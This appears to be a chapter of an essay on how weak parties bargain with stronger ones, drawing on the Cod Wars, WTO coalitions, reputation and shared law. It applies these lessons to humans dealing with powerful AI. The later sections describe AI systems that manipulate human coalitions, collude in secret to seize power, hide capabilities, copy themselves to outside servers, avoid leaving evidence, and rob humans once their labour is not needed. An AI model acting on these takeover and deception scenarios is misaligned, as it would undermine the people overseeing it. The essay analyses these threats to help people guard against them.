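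This is the best statistical evidence available, but it depends on very few cases. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included any offer of this kind, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade. When Poast applied the same method to the years from 1815 to 1859, trade offers appeared to lower the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast argues that this is because European governments did not value free trade much until Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860. That fits the theory, since an offer can only help if the other side wants what it contains. But with so few cases, such a large reversal could also be due to chance.

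It is also hard to tell a serious offer from mere talk. The data on signed alliances come from clauses in the treaties, while the data on failed negotiations come from whatever a historian thought worth mentioning. In 1877, the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, wanted Austria-Hungary to join an alliance against Russia and asked how much money it wanted. That may have been a firm offer or just a way of finding out whether the Austrians were interested. Some sceptics argue that states add other issues to a treaty only when they are already close to agreement, and matching cannot rule this out if the records don't show how close they were.

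A better test is whether linkage changes what states do after they sign. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals and so have trouble finding reliable allies. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. Empty promises would be unlikely to have this effect, although reliable allies may also be more willing to sign trade provisions.

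All of this evidence concerns offers. Linkage used as a threat is harder to count, and the most famous example involves fish.

### The Cod Wars

In the 1950s, Iceland had no armed forces and earned more than 90 percent of its export income from fish. British fishermen had worked the waters around it since the fifteenth century. Between 1952 and 1976, Iceland extended its fishing limit from 3 nautical miles to 200 in four steps. *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) recounts how Britain resisted each extension and lost every time.

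| New limit | Dispute | British response | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 1952–56 | Trawling industry bans landings of fresh Icelandic fish | Industry lifts the ban |
| 12 miles | 1958–61 | Navy protects trawlers | Britain accepts the limit and may fish inside it for three years |
| 50 miles | 1972–73 | Tugs, then the navy | Britain may catch 130,000 tons of cod a year for two years |
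| 200 miles | 1975–76 | Tugs, then the navy | Thirty British trawlers may fish for six months |

Iceland was also a member of NATO, and from 1951 it let the United States station forces at Keflavík, where they watched Soviet ships and aircraft in the North Atlantic. When British ports closed to Icelandic fish, the Soviet Union offered oil in exchange for the fish and quickly became one of Iceland's largest trading partners. This worried the Americans so much that President Eisenhower asked why the United States did not buy all of Iceland's fish. *To the Edge of Nowhere?* (Jóhannesson, 2004) describes growing American pressure on Britain to end the ban. Guðmundsson finds much less evidence that concern for NATO influenced the British at this stage.

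In 1956, a new Icelandic government came to power promising to send the American forces home. After the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, the government let them stay and received a generous American loan. Britain's envoy in Reykjavík thought the Icelandic attitude amounted to "We want your money" and "You can have our base". Historians disagree about how much the loan mattered.

In the next dispute, Iceland made the link an open threat. In the summer of 1958, its prime minister and foreign minister said that Iceland would leave NATO and expel the Americans if Britain sent its navy inside the 12-mile limit. Britain sent it anyway. For most of the next two years, Icelandic gunboats tried to arrest trawlers that British frigates were guarding in small patches of sea. In 1960 a later prime minister, Ólafur Thors, told his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him but couldn't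 give way, because the communists would then take over. This was Schelling's method of gaining bargaining strength from tied hands, though Jóhannesson thinks Iceland's pro-Western parties exaggerated how strong the communists were. In 1961, British ministers told the trawling industry that its interests mattered less than NATO's position in the North Atlantic.

As part of that settlement, Iceland agreed that Britain could challenge any further extension of Iceland's fishing limit at the International Court of Justice. A later government declared that the agreement no longer applied, and in September 1972 it moved the limit to 50 miles. The Icelandic coastguard now had a device for cutting the cables of trawlers' nets. The British navy arrived the following May, and its frigates repeatedly collided with Icelandic gunboats. Iceland announced that it would break off diplomatic relations on 3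 October 1973 if the warships were still there. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, persuaded Britain to withdraw them if Icelandic leaders would come to London for talks.

The last dispute was the roughest. In January 1976, Iceland's prime minister promised to seek support for a deal that would have let Britain catch 65,000 tons of fish, but his coalition partners rejected it. On 19 February, Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain, the only time during the Cold War that one NATO member broke off relations with another. Protesters, including local leaders of pro-Western parties, blocked the roads to the American base. At a NATO meeting in Oslo in May, the United States finally pressed Britain to give in.

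### How much the base explains

British officials had little doubt that the base mattered. Sir Patrick Reilly, who helped negotiate the 1961 settlement, expected that if the navy returned, Iceland would turn to the Soviet Union, leave NATO and demand the removal of the Americans. He called this "political blackmail". Jóhannesson considers the word too strong because most Icelanders sincerely wanted American protection, which also means that Iceland would have hurt itself by carrying out its threat.

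Other explanations depend little on the base. *Troubled Waters*, a thesis on Britain's fishing disputes from 1948 to 1964, describes how Britain also gave way to Norway, Denmark and the Soviet Union, which could not threaten to leave NATO. Guðmundsson considers the obvious reason for Britain's final surrender to be that, by 1976, a 200-mile limit was about to become the general rule in international law. Britain's leaders had told the West German chancellor that Iceland was less important to NATO than its allies believed. Protecting the trawlers was also impractical because, as Steinsson notes, the navy could guard them only if they stayed close together, and then they caught less fish. *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?* emphasises domestic politics, arguing that British leaders were freer to make concessions than Icelandic leaders.

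The base probably affected when Britain gave way, and on what terms, more than whether it eventually did. This still mattered a lot to Iceland. By 1975, scientists from both countries agreed that overfishing had put the stocks in serious danger, so waiting for the law to change could have done Iceland great harm.

### When the other side stops wanting it

In the early 1960s, the US Air Force wanted to withdraw its fighter jets from Keflavík. Icelandic leaders objected that this would leave the country defenceless, and the United States kept the jets there, mainly so that it could keep the base. Thirty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States again proposed to withdraw them. Iceland made the same objection but kept only four to six of the twelve jets.

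In May 2003, the American ambassador announced that the remaining jets would leave within a month. Iceland's prime minister, Davíð Oddsson, replied that if the jets went, the whole defence agreement would go too. This had been a powerful threat during the Cold War, but now a NATO official described Iceland as "strategically on the edge of nowhere". President Bush postponed the decision. Iceland had supported the invasion of Iraq two months before the announcement, but this goodwill did not keep the jets there for long.

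The arrangement ended after an argument about money. Keeping four jets and their rescue helicopters in Iceland required more than 2,000 Americans and cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to two former diplomats, one American and one Icelandic, in CEPA's *How Should the US Treat Greenland?* In 2005, the United States asked Iceland to share the cost. In terms of the earlier example, B was now worth less than 4 and the stronger side was asking for a supplement. The talks failed, and in March 2006 Washington announced that it would close the base. The last American troops left on 30 September, according to *Last U.S. servicemembers to leave Iceland Sept. 30* (Garamone, 2006). Two years later, during the financial crisis, the United States refused to help Iceland financially. *Shelter during the American period* treats this refusal as part of the end of an era in Iceland's foreign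 relations.

Iceland kept its 200-mile fishing limit because by then other coastal states had the same right and wanted to keep it. It lost the American jets, which had stayed only as long as the United States had a reason to send them. Iceland's location became valuable again after Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014. American patrol aircraft began flying regularly from Keflavík, and they now need Iceland's continuing agreement to do so.

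### What humans could offer an AI

For linkage to work with an AI, humans need to offer something that is worth much more to the AI than to them. Legal standing, meaning the right to own property, sign contracts and sue, could be one example. Suppose humans want to inspect the successor that an AI is building, and the AI wants a secure legal title to its data centre. If inspection is issue A and the title is issue B, the swap works with the same numbers as before.

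Legal title to the data centre is valuable to the AI only if courts can stop people, companies or other AIs from taking it. The title would lose most of its value once the AI could defend the data centre itself. An AI that no longer traded with people would also have little use for the right to sue them. Legal standing could still be useful after the AI stopped needing human labour if several powerful AIs preferred going to court to fighting each other, but only as long as those AIs respected the courts.

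Physical inputs such as electricity, chips and repairs are easier to withhold, and in 2026 AI systems cannot do without them. These inputs would keep their value until the AI could produce them itself or had stockpiled enough to outlast a dispute. Unlike Iceland's location, they might never regain that value, since an AI that had built its own power stations would probably keep using them.

Access to institutions includes bank accounts, operating licences, hospital records and permission to run medical trials. Some of these are useful only while they last, so humans can suspend them if the AI breaks its side of a deal. But the AI can copy records on the first day, so humans who gave it their medical data in return for ten years of inspections would have nothing left to withdraw in the second year. They would do better to offer something like a licence that has to be renewed each year in return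 for a continuing promise. A licence is worth having only while the institution that issues it can exclude those without one.

Humans would also need to track how much the AI still wanted each of these things, because they could learn little about that from what they themselves gained in a deal. In 1976, tired of Icelandic demands, President Ford ordered a study of what it would cost to move the Keflavík facilities elsewhere. An AI's spending on generators or private security could be a similar warning, though the AI might be able to calculate the cost of switching without anyone knowing.

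### The stronger side can link issues too

Early in 1976, Iceland's justice minister told the American ambassador, Frederick Irving, that the United States had to defend Iceland against the British. Irving answered by listing what Iceland would lose if it expelled the American forces, though he said he was not making threats. Construction at the base would stop, and so would about $26 million a year in foreign currency. Iceland's airline might lose its special privileges, foreign banks might become less willing to lend, and Americans, who bought more Icelandic fish than anyone else, might buy their fish elsewhere.

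An AI that ran a country's hospitals, payments and food deliveries could produce a much longer list. If humans linked its electricity supply to the ownership of farmland, it could link the farmland to the hospitals. Once every issue is part of the same dispute, the outcome depends on how much each side would lose if all cooperation stopped. This favours the side with more power overall, even if the weaker side had the advantage on the original issue. Irving's list did not decide the dispute in 1976, because the United States still wanted the base more than it wanted to punish Iceland.

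A more capable AI would also see more of the possible ways to combine issues into a package. Ten issues can form more than a thousand combinations, and thirty more than a billion. Some of the packages the AI found would be better for everyone, but it would have no reason to point out the ones that were best for humans.

Suppose humans also control a third issue, C, worth 5 to them and 6 to the AI. Without a deal, the AI has 4 and humans have 7. The AI offers A in return for both B and C, which would give it 15 and humans 10. Humans gain 3, so they may accept. But if they had swapped only A for B, they would have had 15 and the AI 9, and both would have been better off than without a deal. By including C, humans give up 5 and get nothing more in return. They can guard against this by asking what they are getting for each item and, if they notice the smaller swap, by offering it themselves.

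Humans might also benefit from a link they never formally propose. In 1971, Iceland's fisheries minister, Lúðvík Jósepsson, told public meetings that the fishing limits and the American base were separate matters. Guðmundsson calls this very clever, because Jósepsson knew the public would connect the two as soon as British warships appeared. A government that makes no demand gives the other side less of an opening to respond with its own. An AI would probably see what the government was doing, but it would still have to take account of voters who really were angry enough to cut off its power.

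## Coalitions and control of what the AI needs

Cutting off an AI's electricity does it little harm if it can buy electricity from the country next door. An AI could therefore depend completely on humans and still have no reason to treat any particular group of them well. To have leverage, a group needs a chokepoint, an input that the AI needs and can get from only one seller or one united group.

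Mohseni proves this with a model in which several identical human groups can each supply something the AI needs. Each group names the payoff it wants in return, and the AI deals with the group that asks for least. If that group asks for more than its disagreement payoff (what it would have without a deal), another can ask for slightly less and take its place. This competition continues until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff, which is also what the losers get, however badly the AI needs the input. If the groups have different disagreement payoffs, the group with the lowest one makes the deal and gets at most the second-lowest.

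### Three groups and one buyer

Suppose the input is worth 90 to the AI, each of three groups has enough of it, and nobody gets anything without a deal. The AI would lose 90 if all three groups refused to sell, but nothing if only one refused, because it could buy from another. Competition between the groups therefore pushes the price down to about 0.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, gives the groups a little more credit. If the parties arrive one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds to the total, averaged over all possible orders. In this example, a group adds 90 if the AI arrives first and the group second, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. It adds nothing in the other 22, so each group's value is 7.5.

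An arbitrator might choose that division, but nothing forces the AI to accept it while it can play the groups off against each other. The groups do better by selling together. If they then split the 90 evenly with the AI, they get 45, or 15 each.

| Situation | Each group gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Any group will do, and they compete | about 0 | about 90 |
| Any group will do, Shapley value | 7.5 | 67.5 |
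| Any group will do, but they sell as one | 15 | 45 |
| Each group holds a different essential part, Shapley value | 22.5 | 22.5 |

In the bottom row, the AI needs something from all three groups, so any one of them can stop it. These groups would lose by merging, because a single seller that split the 90 evenly with the AI would get 45, which is again only 15 for each group. Coalitions help groups that could replace each other, but those groups also find it hardest to stay together.

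### The temptation to sell separately

The AI could offer one member of the coalition 20 to sell separately. That member would gain 5, the AI would save 25, and the other two groups would get nothing. The other two can anticipate this. Once a group suspects that another is about to sell, it expects to get nothing by holding out, so even an offer of 1 looks attractive. In *Bargaining Together in Cancun*, Narlikar and Tussie (2003) describe the same process among weak countries in trade talks, where a single defection makes the remaining members afraid of being left alone.

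A contract could remove both the temptation to sell separately and the fear that another group will do so first. Suppose it requires any group that sells separately to pay the other two 15 each. The AI would pay a defector at most 45, because it can buy from the whole coalition for that price. After paying the penalty of 30, the defector would have at most 15, which it could have had by staying. The other two would also have 15 each, so they would have no reason to sell first.

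This needs a court that can collect the 30, even if the AI pays the defector secretly or pressures the judges. Without a court, members might stay loyal to protect future sales. If the groups sell the input every year, and one defection would end the coalition for good, a defector gets at most 45 once instead of 15 every year. Staying is better for a group if its yearly discount factor is above two thirds. But the AI could get around this by offering one group 20 a year for thirty years, and with that deal it would hardly need the others.

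The coalition also has to include everyone who could supply the input. A fourth group outside it could sell the AI all it needs, and a high price gives outsiders a reason to start producing.

### Medicines at Doha

Small and poor countries have a lot of experience bargaining with more powerful ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works by consensus, so any member can in principle block a decision, but a small country that does so alone faces all the pressure to back down. Negotiators from small states value coalitions for their pooled expertise and extra political weight, but are less confident that coalitions protect them from retaliation.

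One of the most surprising successes came at a WTO conference in Doha in November 2001. The WTO's TRIPS agreement requires members to protect patents, including those on medicines, but it lets a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows a company to make a patented drug without the owner's permission in return for payment. Poor countries with severe AIDS epidemics had reason to fear using this right. The United States had withheld trade benefits from South Africa over its medicines law and brought a WTO case against Brazil. Human Rights Watch (2001) reported that the United States had also threatened Thailand with less favourable trade status, and that no low-income developing country had yet obtained a compulsory licence for AIDS drugs.

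African governments proposed a declaration that nothing in TRIPS should stop countries from protecting public health, and more than 50 countries supported it by the time of the conference. The United States responded by offering the poorest countries until 2016, instead of 2006, to introduce patents on medicines, and by offering countries in sub-Saharan Africa temporary protection from certain WTO complaints. It offered neither to Brazil, which could make the generic drugs. ’t Hoen (2003), in *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines*, reports that observers saw the offer as an attempt to divide and conquer.

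The coalition turned down the temporary protection from complaints, accepted the extra time, and got a declaration. Brazil and the United States largely worked out its final wording, which was that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health. Governments could decide when to issue a compulsory licence and what counted as an emergency.

*Reframing the issue* (Odell, 2006) calls this a significant and unexpected gain for a coalition "lacking obvious power". But the coalition did have one important kind of power, because rich countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks at Doha and needed the developing countries' consent. They could not get that consent elsewhere as long as the coalition stayed together. On the opening day, the WTO's director-general said that the dispute over medicines could prevent the launch.

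Unity was one of several causes. Public outrage had already embarrassed American politicians and helped persuade 39 drug companies to drop a lawsuit against South Africa. Then, weeks before the conference, anthrax attacks in the United States raised fears of a shortage of the antibiotic Cipro. The United States and Canada said they were willing to set aside its patent if necessary, which made it hard to tell poor countries they could not do the same for AIDS drugs. A later review, *Public health advocacy strategies to influence policy agendas*, found five studies that considered acting as a bloc important to the result, but this evidence does not show what the coalition would have achieved without the anthrax scare.

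The gains were also more limited than they looked. Countries without drug factories still could not easily import generic drugs made under licence elsewhere, and the WTO did not agree on a procedure for this until 2003. A strong party that loses to a coalition can also still negotiate with its members separately. Kerry and Lee (2007), in *TRIPS, the Doha declaration and paragraph 6 decision*, warn that regional and bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent rules could further reduce poor people's access to medicines.

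### Farm trade at Cancún

Another coalition at Doha, the Like Minded Group, did much worse. It had 14 members and a well-organised set of proposals, but it offered the rich countries nothing until they had met its demands. Odell (2006), in *The strict distributive strategy for a bargaining coalition*, concludes that it suffered a major loss and made only small gains. Narlikar and Tussie explain that when a coalition demands a great deal and gives nothing back, the other side can concede less by winning over a few members with side deals than by satisfying all of them.

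By the next conference, in Cancún, Mexico, in September 2003, developing countries had learned from this. The United States and the European Union had jointly proposed an agriculture deal that would have left many of their farm subsidies in place. Brazil and India wrote an alternative, China joined them, and the coalition became known as the G22. Its members seemed unlikely partners, since Brazil and Argentina wanted to export more food, while India had about 650 million farmers to protect from imports. The coalition agreed to ask for deep cuts in rich countries' subsidies, with exceptions that would let poorer countries keep some of their own protection.

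Outsiders expected the G22 to fall apart. The United States reportedly offered some Central American members larger export quotas and threatened to slow regional trade integration. Rumours of splits also spread, and such rumours can be enough to cause a split. But the smaller members could see that Brazil, China and India were holding firm, and the coalition survived.

The G22 went home with nothing when the conference collapsed on its last day over investment, competition policy and other matters, before the argument about agriculture had reached a decisive point. Nobody knows whether the coalition would have stayed together through a final night of offers and threats. Narlikar and Tussie think it should have started to make concessions once it had proved its unity. Making concessions is difficult for any coalition, because each demand is there to keep some member loyal, and dropping it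 gives that member a reason to leave. Larger members can help by compensating smaller ones, and Ismail mentions better access to the larger members' markets as one way to do this.

Coalition members also need to know what the other side is offering their partners. When the European Union negotiated trade agreements with groups of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries in the 2000s, many depended on European officials for news of the other groups' talks. Human groups that relied on an AI for news and analysis could easily end up in the same position. The AI could tell each group, perhaps truthfully, that another was about to sign.

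The recent dispute over Greenland is harder to interpret. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a months-long standoff in which President Trump repeatedly threatened to annex the island. It ended in September 2026 with an agreement between the United States and Denmark "together with the Government of Greenland", so the United States did not negotiate it with the Greenlanders alone. But *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (CBS News, 2026) quotes Trump as saying the agreement gave the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs, in Greenland". Support from Denmark's allies may have made annexation less attractive. The United States may also have got most of what it wanted without needing to annex anything.

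### Chips, power and data centres

AI needs chips, electricity and data centres, so a group that controlled any one of them could stop an AI by itself. Chips come closest to being controlled by one group. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of those chips. Data centres are less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own a large part of the world's capacity, but an AI that one of them turned away could try another. Electricity is even less concentrated, with thousands of producers.

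The tightest chokepoints are slow to have any effect. If ASML stopped selling machines tomorrow, existing factories could go on making chips, and the chips already in data centres could run for years. Cutting off a data centre's electricity would stop it within days at most, once its backup generators ran out of fuel. But that threat would require many power companies to act together, so anyone who wanted faster leverage would have to organise a large coalition, with all the problems the G22 faced.

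Even a perfect chokepoint mainly benefits whoever controls it. In the example with three groups, if only one group had the input, it would get 45 from the AI and the other two would get nothing. Humans as a whole would receive the same total as when all three sold together, and the AI would have no reason to care how they divided it.

Mohseni calculates a case in which 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI does not care about humans at all, these people stay above their pre-AI standard of living until it can produce about 92 percent of its full output without them. The other 95 percent need the AI to care about human welfare much sooner. When it can produce half of its full output alone, it has to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 out of 1 to keep them as well off as before, and at 90 percent, the weight has to be 0.96.

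This gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more in a conflict. If they matched the small group in both respects, they would not need the AI to care about them when it could produce half of its output alone. The assumption about bargaining power is easy to defend, since most people can replace one another and so cannot ask for much. How much they would lose in a conflict depends on factors such as who controls the food supply, which could vary a lot between countries.

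The owners of a chokepoint might share what they gained, or governments might force them to. The Netherlands can tax ASML, and it already restricts where the company may sell its most advanced machines. But a government that relied on payments from an AI would need its citizens less. Mohseni points out that states which depend little on taxes tend to be less accountable to their people. The AI could also make sharing harder by paying the owner extra, perhaps 50 instead of 45, to help weaken everyone else's position.

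People without a chokepoint of their own can still have leverage over those who control one. ASML cannot build its machines without thousands of engineers and suppliers, and a power company needs its repair crews. If, before the AI could replace them, these workers and suppliers insisted that the public get a share of the gains, the owners might have to agree.

### Allying with one AI against another

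If there are several powerful AIs with different goals, humans could join a coalition with some of them and might gain far more influence than their own strength would suggest. Suppose two rival AIs each control 45 percent of all military and economic power, humans control 10 percent, and any side with more than half can impose its terms. No party can win alone, but any two can win together. All three are therefore equally useful as partners, and each has a Shapley value of one third. Humans would have the same value with 2 percent of the power if the AIs had 49 percent each.

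Humans would be worth nothing as a partner if one AI grew to 51 percent, or once their ally had defeated its rival. They would therefore do better to help the weaker AI survive than to help either AI win. Small states between two great powers have traditionally followed this policy, but an AI could grow much faster than a state, and humans might not notice in time which AI was ahead.

The calculation also assumes that the AIs are as willing to join with humans as with each other, which AI safety researchers dispute. The hopeful side of the argument is that a conspiracy can easily fail, because any one of several AIs plotting against humans can reveal the plot. Each knows that humans need only one informer, and that the second to come forward will have little left to offer. The AIs would then be competing to inform, just as the three human groups compete to supply one AI.

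Humans can also make their offers openly and back them with courts they have other reasons to maintain. An AI planning to seize power is already planning to lie and break the law, so its allies have little reason to trust its promises. For similar reasons, human revolutionaries have often turned on each other after winning.

Sceptics reply that the AIs might not need to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep enough power after a takeover to defend its share. They could probably communicate secretly, and copies of the same model might not regard each other as rivals. Sceptics also argue that humans might never make a good enough offer. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible might inform on the others only in return for a large share of everything, and people could refuse to give that up even if it were the only way to keep the rest.

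A much smaller offer could win over an AI that gained little from each additional resource. One company or government could make the offer without the agreement of all humanity. A company could put money in an account for the AI, but it would need a government's help to give the AI legal rights that later governments were unlikely to take away.

The hardest problem may be deciding whom to believe. An AI could accuse an honest rival of plotting, and two AIs could each accuse the other with arguments no human could follow. Humans could check some evidence, such as records of a system trying to copy itself to an outside server, or tests showing that it knew an answer and hid it. Plotters who expected an informer would avoid leaving such evidence and choose plans too complicated to explain to people. But they would at least have to give up simpler plans, which are often the most likely to work.

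Humans probably have the best chance of finding allies among AIs while they can still enforce the rewards they promise and check for themselves whether AIs' accusations about each other are true. An offer made then could help even if no AI ever accepted it, because any AI considering joining a plot would know that its partners had the same offer.

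## Using the stronger side's commitments to others

Humans with nothing to withhold might still be safe if harming them would damage an AI's dealings with somebody else. A large company that cheats a small supplier may hardly notice the supplier's anger, but it will notice if its other suppliers start asking for payment in advance. The small supplier doesn't control this leverage. Its strength depends on what third parties learn, how they react, and how much the stronger side needs them.

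### Reputation

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens and the chain shares the market, they get 2 each. If the chain starts a price war instead, both get 0.

The chain might start a price war in the first town to frighten off the other 19 rivals. But in the twentieth town no rivals are left to frighten, so the chain will share the market. The nineteenth rival can see that a price war in its own town would not change what happens in the twentieth, so it expects the chain to share the nineteenth town too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival opens a shop and the chain earns 40, although it would have earned 100 if they had all stayed out. Selten accepted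 the logic but didn't believe that a sensible chain would behave this way.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered an answer in 1982. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, so that the rivals stay unsure whether it enjoys them. With *n* towns left, a rival stays out if it thinks this chance is above (1/2)ⁿ. If the rivals start by putting it at 1 percent, the first 14 stay out.

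A similar calculation can protect weak parties. Suppose an AI buys parts from 20 towns in turn, and each town has to deliver before the AI pays. A town gains 1 if the AI pays and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the towns think there is a 1 percent chance that the AI always pays its debts, even an AI with no scruples will pay the first 13, because cheating one of them would end its business with the rest. After that it may cheat, and it becomes more likely to as fewer towns remain. The third town is therefore quite safe, even though it has no power over the AI. But an AI that expected to make its own parts within a year would be in the same position as one with few towns left, so it might cheat even the early ones.

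Reputation can also make a strong party harsher. The chain in Selten's story wants its rivals to fear it, and so did Athens. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys told the Melians that Athens's subjects would see Melian friendship as a sign of Athenian weakness and Melian hatred as proof of Athenian power. A strong party is rewarded for honesty when its suppliers can refuse to trade, but it may have a reason to make an example of somebody when its subjects would rebel if they dared. An AI that relied on taxing people against their will would be in Athens's position.

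### Small allies

A weaker ally can gain leverage from the stronger side's promises to other allies, who may doubt those promises if it is abandoned. *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, compared the United States to an elephant yoked to a team of smaller animals that often managed to lead it. The more American leaders believed that every ally mattered in the struggle against communism, the less believable it was that they would abandon one. Small allies also made friends inside the American government, where a military agency might value a base more than the president did, and they appealed directly to the American public.

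South Korea obstructed its ally, the United States, and still won concessions from it. In June 1953 its president, Syngman Rhee, opposed the armistice that the United States was negotiating to end the Korean War. He released about 27,000 prisoners whose fate was one of the main subjects of the talks. American officials had considered overthrowing him, but instead they offered him a defence treaty and economic aid, and he agreed not to obstruct the armistice. Iceland's membership of NATO gave it similar leverage over Britain.

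Fifty years after Keohane, James's *Influencing the United States* sorted the tactics of junior allies into bargaining, lobbying, and building political and institutional bonds. Lobbying works best on a divided government. Long's *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022) advises small states to ask how far their wishes are from the great power's current policy, how much its policymakers care about the issue, and whether those policymakers agree with each other. If an AI's copies all pursued the same goal, its human allies would have no equivalent of a friendly general to lobby. They would have to rely on the AI's other allies noticing how it treated its human ones.

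### Rules the strong side has signed

Powerful states accept rules partly because forcing each weak state to comply would take more resources. Snidal and colleagues explain that powerful states accept some limits on themselves in return for an easier way to get much of what they want. Weak states often prefer even unfair rules to none. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) adds that international organisations reduce the resources weak states need for diplomacy.

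Voting rules can give a small country a lot of power. The European Union (EU) can impose sanctions only if every member government agrees, so one government can hold up a package until it gets something in return. How much it can get depends on what the others could do without it. If the sanctions are worth 50 to the other members when the whole EU imposes them, and 45 when those members act separately, the veto is worth at most 5, however serious the crisis is.

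Rules also give weak states procedures they can use and sometimes change. Brazil won two landmark trade cases, one against the United States and one against the EU. The Caribbean island of St Lucia overturned a rule that only government officials could attend World Trade Organization hearings. After that, small countries could bring in outside experts. African, Caribbean and Pacific states got harmless-looking procedural steps into an agreement with the EU, and those steps later made it harder for the EU to suspend the states' benefits.

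The threat of retaliation limits how far a weaker side can use these commitments. Large states have threatened to restrict imports from weak ones that were considering filing a trade complaint. Some governments deal with such pressure by missing controversial votes at the United Nations, since an absence attracts less attention than an abstention.

An AI might join an electricity authority in which every region had a veto over new power lines, if overcoming each region's resistance separately would be worse for it than joining. The veto would then be worth whatever the AI would lose by leaving the authority and building its own lines.

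### Principles the strong side has professed

After communist rule collapsed in 1989, ten countries in central and eastern Europe wanted to join the European Community, which became the EU. They had little to bargain with. The Community accounted for 40 to 65 percent of most of these countries' trade, but they accounted for no more than about 5 percent of its members' trade on average. Only three of the 12 members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France had reason to fear that Germany would gain influence. The first applicants got association agreements in 1991, which opened up trade but made exceptions for food, textiles, coal and steel, the goods in which the applicants could compete.

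By March 1998 the EU had nevertheless opened membership talks with five of them. Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap*, explains this by "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. The Community's founding treaty allowed any European state to apply, and for decades its leaders had publicly regretted the division of the continent. They didn't have to act on those statements while the Cold War lasted. Once it ended, the applicants and their supporters inside the Community quoted the leaders' words back to them. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, complained about "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" from governments that opposed trade concessions on Monday.

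The reluctant governments kept their views but found it embarrassing to object, especially since each step was small. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in their hopes of joining the Community, while still obstructing any commitment by the Community as a whole. Hungary's prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word. In 1993 the Community promised membership to associated countries that met its conditions. Its members still fought hard over minor trade concessions, where no great principle was at stake.

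Schimmelfennig acknowledges having no direct evidence of the governments' motives. Much of the evidence for the theory is that opponents fell silent, as it predicts, but they may also have kept quiet because membership was years away and they could still veto it at the end.

A later test gives the theory partial support. Ulrich Sedelmeier examines 11 vetoes against countries trying to join the EU or NATO in Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*. If the theory is right, members will veto only on grounds that the organisation recognises, unless the vetoing government has itself moved away from the organisation's democratic values. Three vetoes fit, four do not, and four are unclear. Greece, for example, blocked what is now North Macedonia for about ten years in a dispute over the country's name.

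Ukraine has had more success. It applied to join the EU within five days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, presented its defence as a defence of European values, and became a candidate in June. But the Russian threat gave EU governments another reason to accept it as a candidate.

People could try the same method on an AI that had professed principles. They would need an audience whose opinion mattered to the AI, and the AI would argue better than they did. France tried to delay enlargement by saying that the Community had to strengthen its institutions first, but this failed partly because Germany, which supported enlargement, wanted stronger institutions too. A far more capable AI would probably find a better excuse for not acting on its principles.

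### A law that AIs also need

The audience that matters most to an AI might be other AIs. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about what future robots value than about whether robots and humans share a law both can accept. He compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who will respect their property. If AIs used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they would have a reason not to break it when dealing with humans.

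*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why this might work without any kindness. Law is stable when a large majority will take the side of whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must recruit a new majority in secret, and every recruit could report the plot. A successful robbery would also make the next one easier to organise, and many of the robbers would then have to fear becoming victims themselves. Hanson, in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, points out that people could rob today's retirees this way but don't.

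Suppose each AI owns 100 and would gain 5 by joining the others in seizing everything humans own, but doing so creates a risk that it will later lose everything it has. A risk of 5 percent is enough to make this a bad deal. If humans owned as much as the AIs, so that each AI would gain 100, the risk would have to be at least 50 percent to deter them. Shared law therefore protects humans much better if they have modest savings than if they still own most of the world. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the second case to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, which are laws nobody would expect to last.

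According to the same page, AIs could agree on an exception for humans. Nobody who sees a farmer taking eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. If AIs saw humans the same way, an AI could rob humans without making other AIs fear that it would rob them too. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds, and then they wouldn't need to judge each other by past behaviour.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that AIs could inspect each other so thoroughly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, who expect AIs to want human labour, Assadi argues that shared law could protect people who produce nothing. Today's AIs will also become obsolete, and they could then lose their own property if the law let useless owners be dispossessed. Upgrades might keep AIs useful, but Assadi asks why they could not do the same for humans.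 Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, replies that AIs may be easier to upgrade, partly because it is easier to look inside them than inside a brain. The AIs could also deny property rights to anyone who was not an AI, rather than to anyone who was useless, which would leave obsolete AIs safe.

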